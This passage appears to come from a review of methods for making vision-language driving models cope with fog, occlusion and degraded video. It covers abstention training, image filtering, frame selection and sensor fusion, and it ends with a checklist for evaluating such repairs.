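Nguyen and colleagues first trained a model to answer each DriveAnswer question when the evidence was complete and to abstain when it was reduced. ROVA's reward discourages this behavior. A second training run added training to draw boxes around the relevant objects. A third also rewarded the model directly for preferring the answer more strongly with complete evidence than with reduced evidence. Each run started from the original model.

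| Training | Gemma: pair success | Gemma: joint score | Qwen: pair success | Qwen: joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and abstention | 81.20% | 42.79% | 82.86% | 39.01% |
| With boxes | 82.05% | 62.37% | 81.70% | 62.26% |
| With boxes and direct comparison | 82.44% | 63.29% | 82.08% | 62.83% |

*Results for Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The joint score requires pair success and a correct box for every required object.*

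Gemma's joint score nearly triples from its untrained 21.55%. The direct comparison adds less than a point for either model, which could be chance.

The first run is the most informative about the cause. Qwen's pair success rose from 17.42% to 82.86%, while the share of questions on which it located every object fell from 47.42% to 43.18%. Failure to locate the objects therefore wasn't the main reason Qwen had answered without enough evidence, and it needed training in when to abstain.

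Training didn't improve results on every type of question, which the average doesn't show. On questions about how a road user relates to a lane or crossing, Gemma's pair success was 51.89% before training and 48.65% after the full version of the training.

The models may also have learned to count frames instead of judging the evidence. After the full training, both abstained on every reduced version of the motion questions, which a model could do by counting frames because one frame is never enough to show movement. Fog obscures the evidence without changing the number of frames, so a model that relied on counting would still answer. Testing the trained models on clips with progressively thicker fog would show whether they use this shortcut.

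Training on driving decisions worked less well. In separate runs that included them, Gemma and Qwen chose the right action on 63% to 76% of the complete versions, up from below 20% before training. Always answering SLOW would score 77%, so much of the increase could come from learning to answer SLOW more often. Accuracy for each action would show whether the models had learned when to stop.

### Filtering the images

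Image filters are an easy repair to try for a suspected perception error because they don't change the model. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six on Alpamayo R1's camera images: two strengths of Gaussian smoothing, two of median smoothing, JPEG compression, and a bilateral filter, which smooths noise and is designed to keep edges.

None of the methods gave a statistically significant gain. The bilateral filter did best, reducing the average path deviation by 0.7 metres from about 22 metres. That deviation combines 64 points on the path, so the reduction is equivalent to about 9 centimetres at each point. In fog, the bilateral filter slightly increased the deviation.

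These results are weak evidence of whether the original errors were perception errors. Smoothing can reduce noise, but it can't restore contrast lost to fog and may blur small cues such as brake lights. The test clips were probably also unusually difficult. Their average deviation with the strongest noise and no filter was 23.7 metres, while other figures in the paper imply about 16 metres across all clips.

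Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the filters reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres on badly affected clips (above 30 metres) and increased it by 7.9 metres on mildly affected ones (below 10 metres). They recommend filtering only when the degradation is severe.

This pattern could simply be due to chance. Alpamayo's paths are partly random, so some clips deviate by more than 30 metres, and others by less than 10, because of luck. If anything disturbs the random sequence, the first group will tend to improve and the second to get worse, even if filtering does nothing useful. Rerunning the unfiltered clips with a new random seed would measure this effect. Without that control, the pattern isn't a good reason to install a filter that switches on in bad weather.

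### Choosing frames and adding information

If only some frames are bad, a system can give them less weight or discard them. He, Choi and Yoon's system discards the worst frames, and it lost little accuracy on drone actions when the researchers degraded about half of the frames.

Something besides discarding bad frames must also contribute to the system's good results. On clean video, where there are few bad frames to discard, it already scored about 10 points higher than the best of the five ordinary models tested on the same kind of question. To isolate the effect of frame selection, a tester could discard the same number of frames at random and compare the results.

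Discarding poor frames works well when an occluder passes quickly. It helps little when fog covers the whole clip, and it can do harm if a poor frame is the only one that shows a brake light. It also leaves gaps in time, which can make a turn harder to follow. Sampling more frames avoids these gaps but takes more computation.

Other changes made at inference time have worked poorly. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o became less accurate in fog when the prompt named the degradation. Piórczyński and colleagues rescaled activations, but this didn't improve the models' own answers.

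Radar and laser scanners can supply evidence that a camera lacks, but the model has to understand their output. The models in ObsDriveBench were better at judging what the camera shows than at judging what all the sensors show. The questions about other sensors may be harder, so this result doesn't show that adding sensors lowers accuracy on the same question.

A fair test would be to ask the model for the next action in the same foggy scene with the camera alone, with the camera and radar, and with the camera and radar data from another scene. If the matching radar data corrects the action and the mismatched data doesn't, the model is using the radar. Adding object positions from a dataset's annotations to the prompt, as Yu and colleagues did, can help locate the fault in the same way, but a real car wouldn't have those annotations.

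### A checklist for judging a repair

1. **Natural footage.** Test on real fog, rain, snow and occlusion that played no part in training or in choosing the settings. Include clear-weather clips from similar roads, so that a general improvement doesn't look like better handling of fog.

2. **Unseen degradations.** Leave at least one type out of training, and test several strengths of the others. Preferably use different software for the test, because a model can learn the quirks of one fog generator.

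3. **Clean accuracy.** Count the answers that the repair corrects and those it breaks, on clean and degraded video, because the net gain hides both. Train a control model on the clean copies for the same number of steps.

4. **Abstention.** Include clips in which the cue has gone completely. The repaired model should abstain on questions about that cue and choose a cautious action where it has to act. Check that it still answers when the evidence is sufficient.

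5. **Base rates.** Report accuracy separately for left, right, straight on, slowing and stopping. Compare the total with always giving the commonest answer, and run the repaired model without the video.

6. **Motion.** Play some clips backwards. A camera turning left then appears to turn right, so a model that uses the order of the frames should change its answer about the direction of the turn. Then let the repaired model drive in closed loop, and count wrong turns, collisions and unnecessary stops, since a higher score on questions may not change the path.
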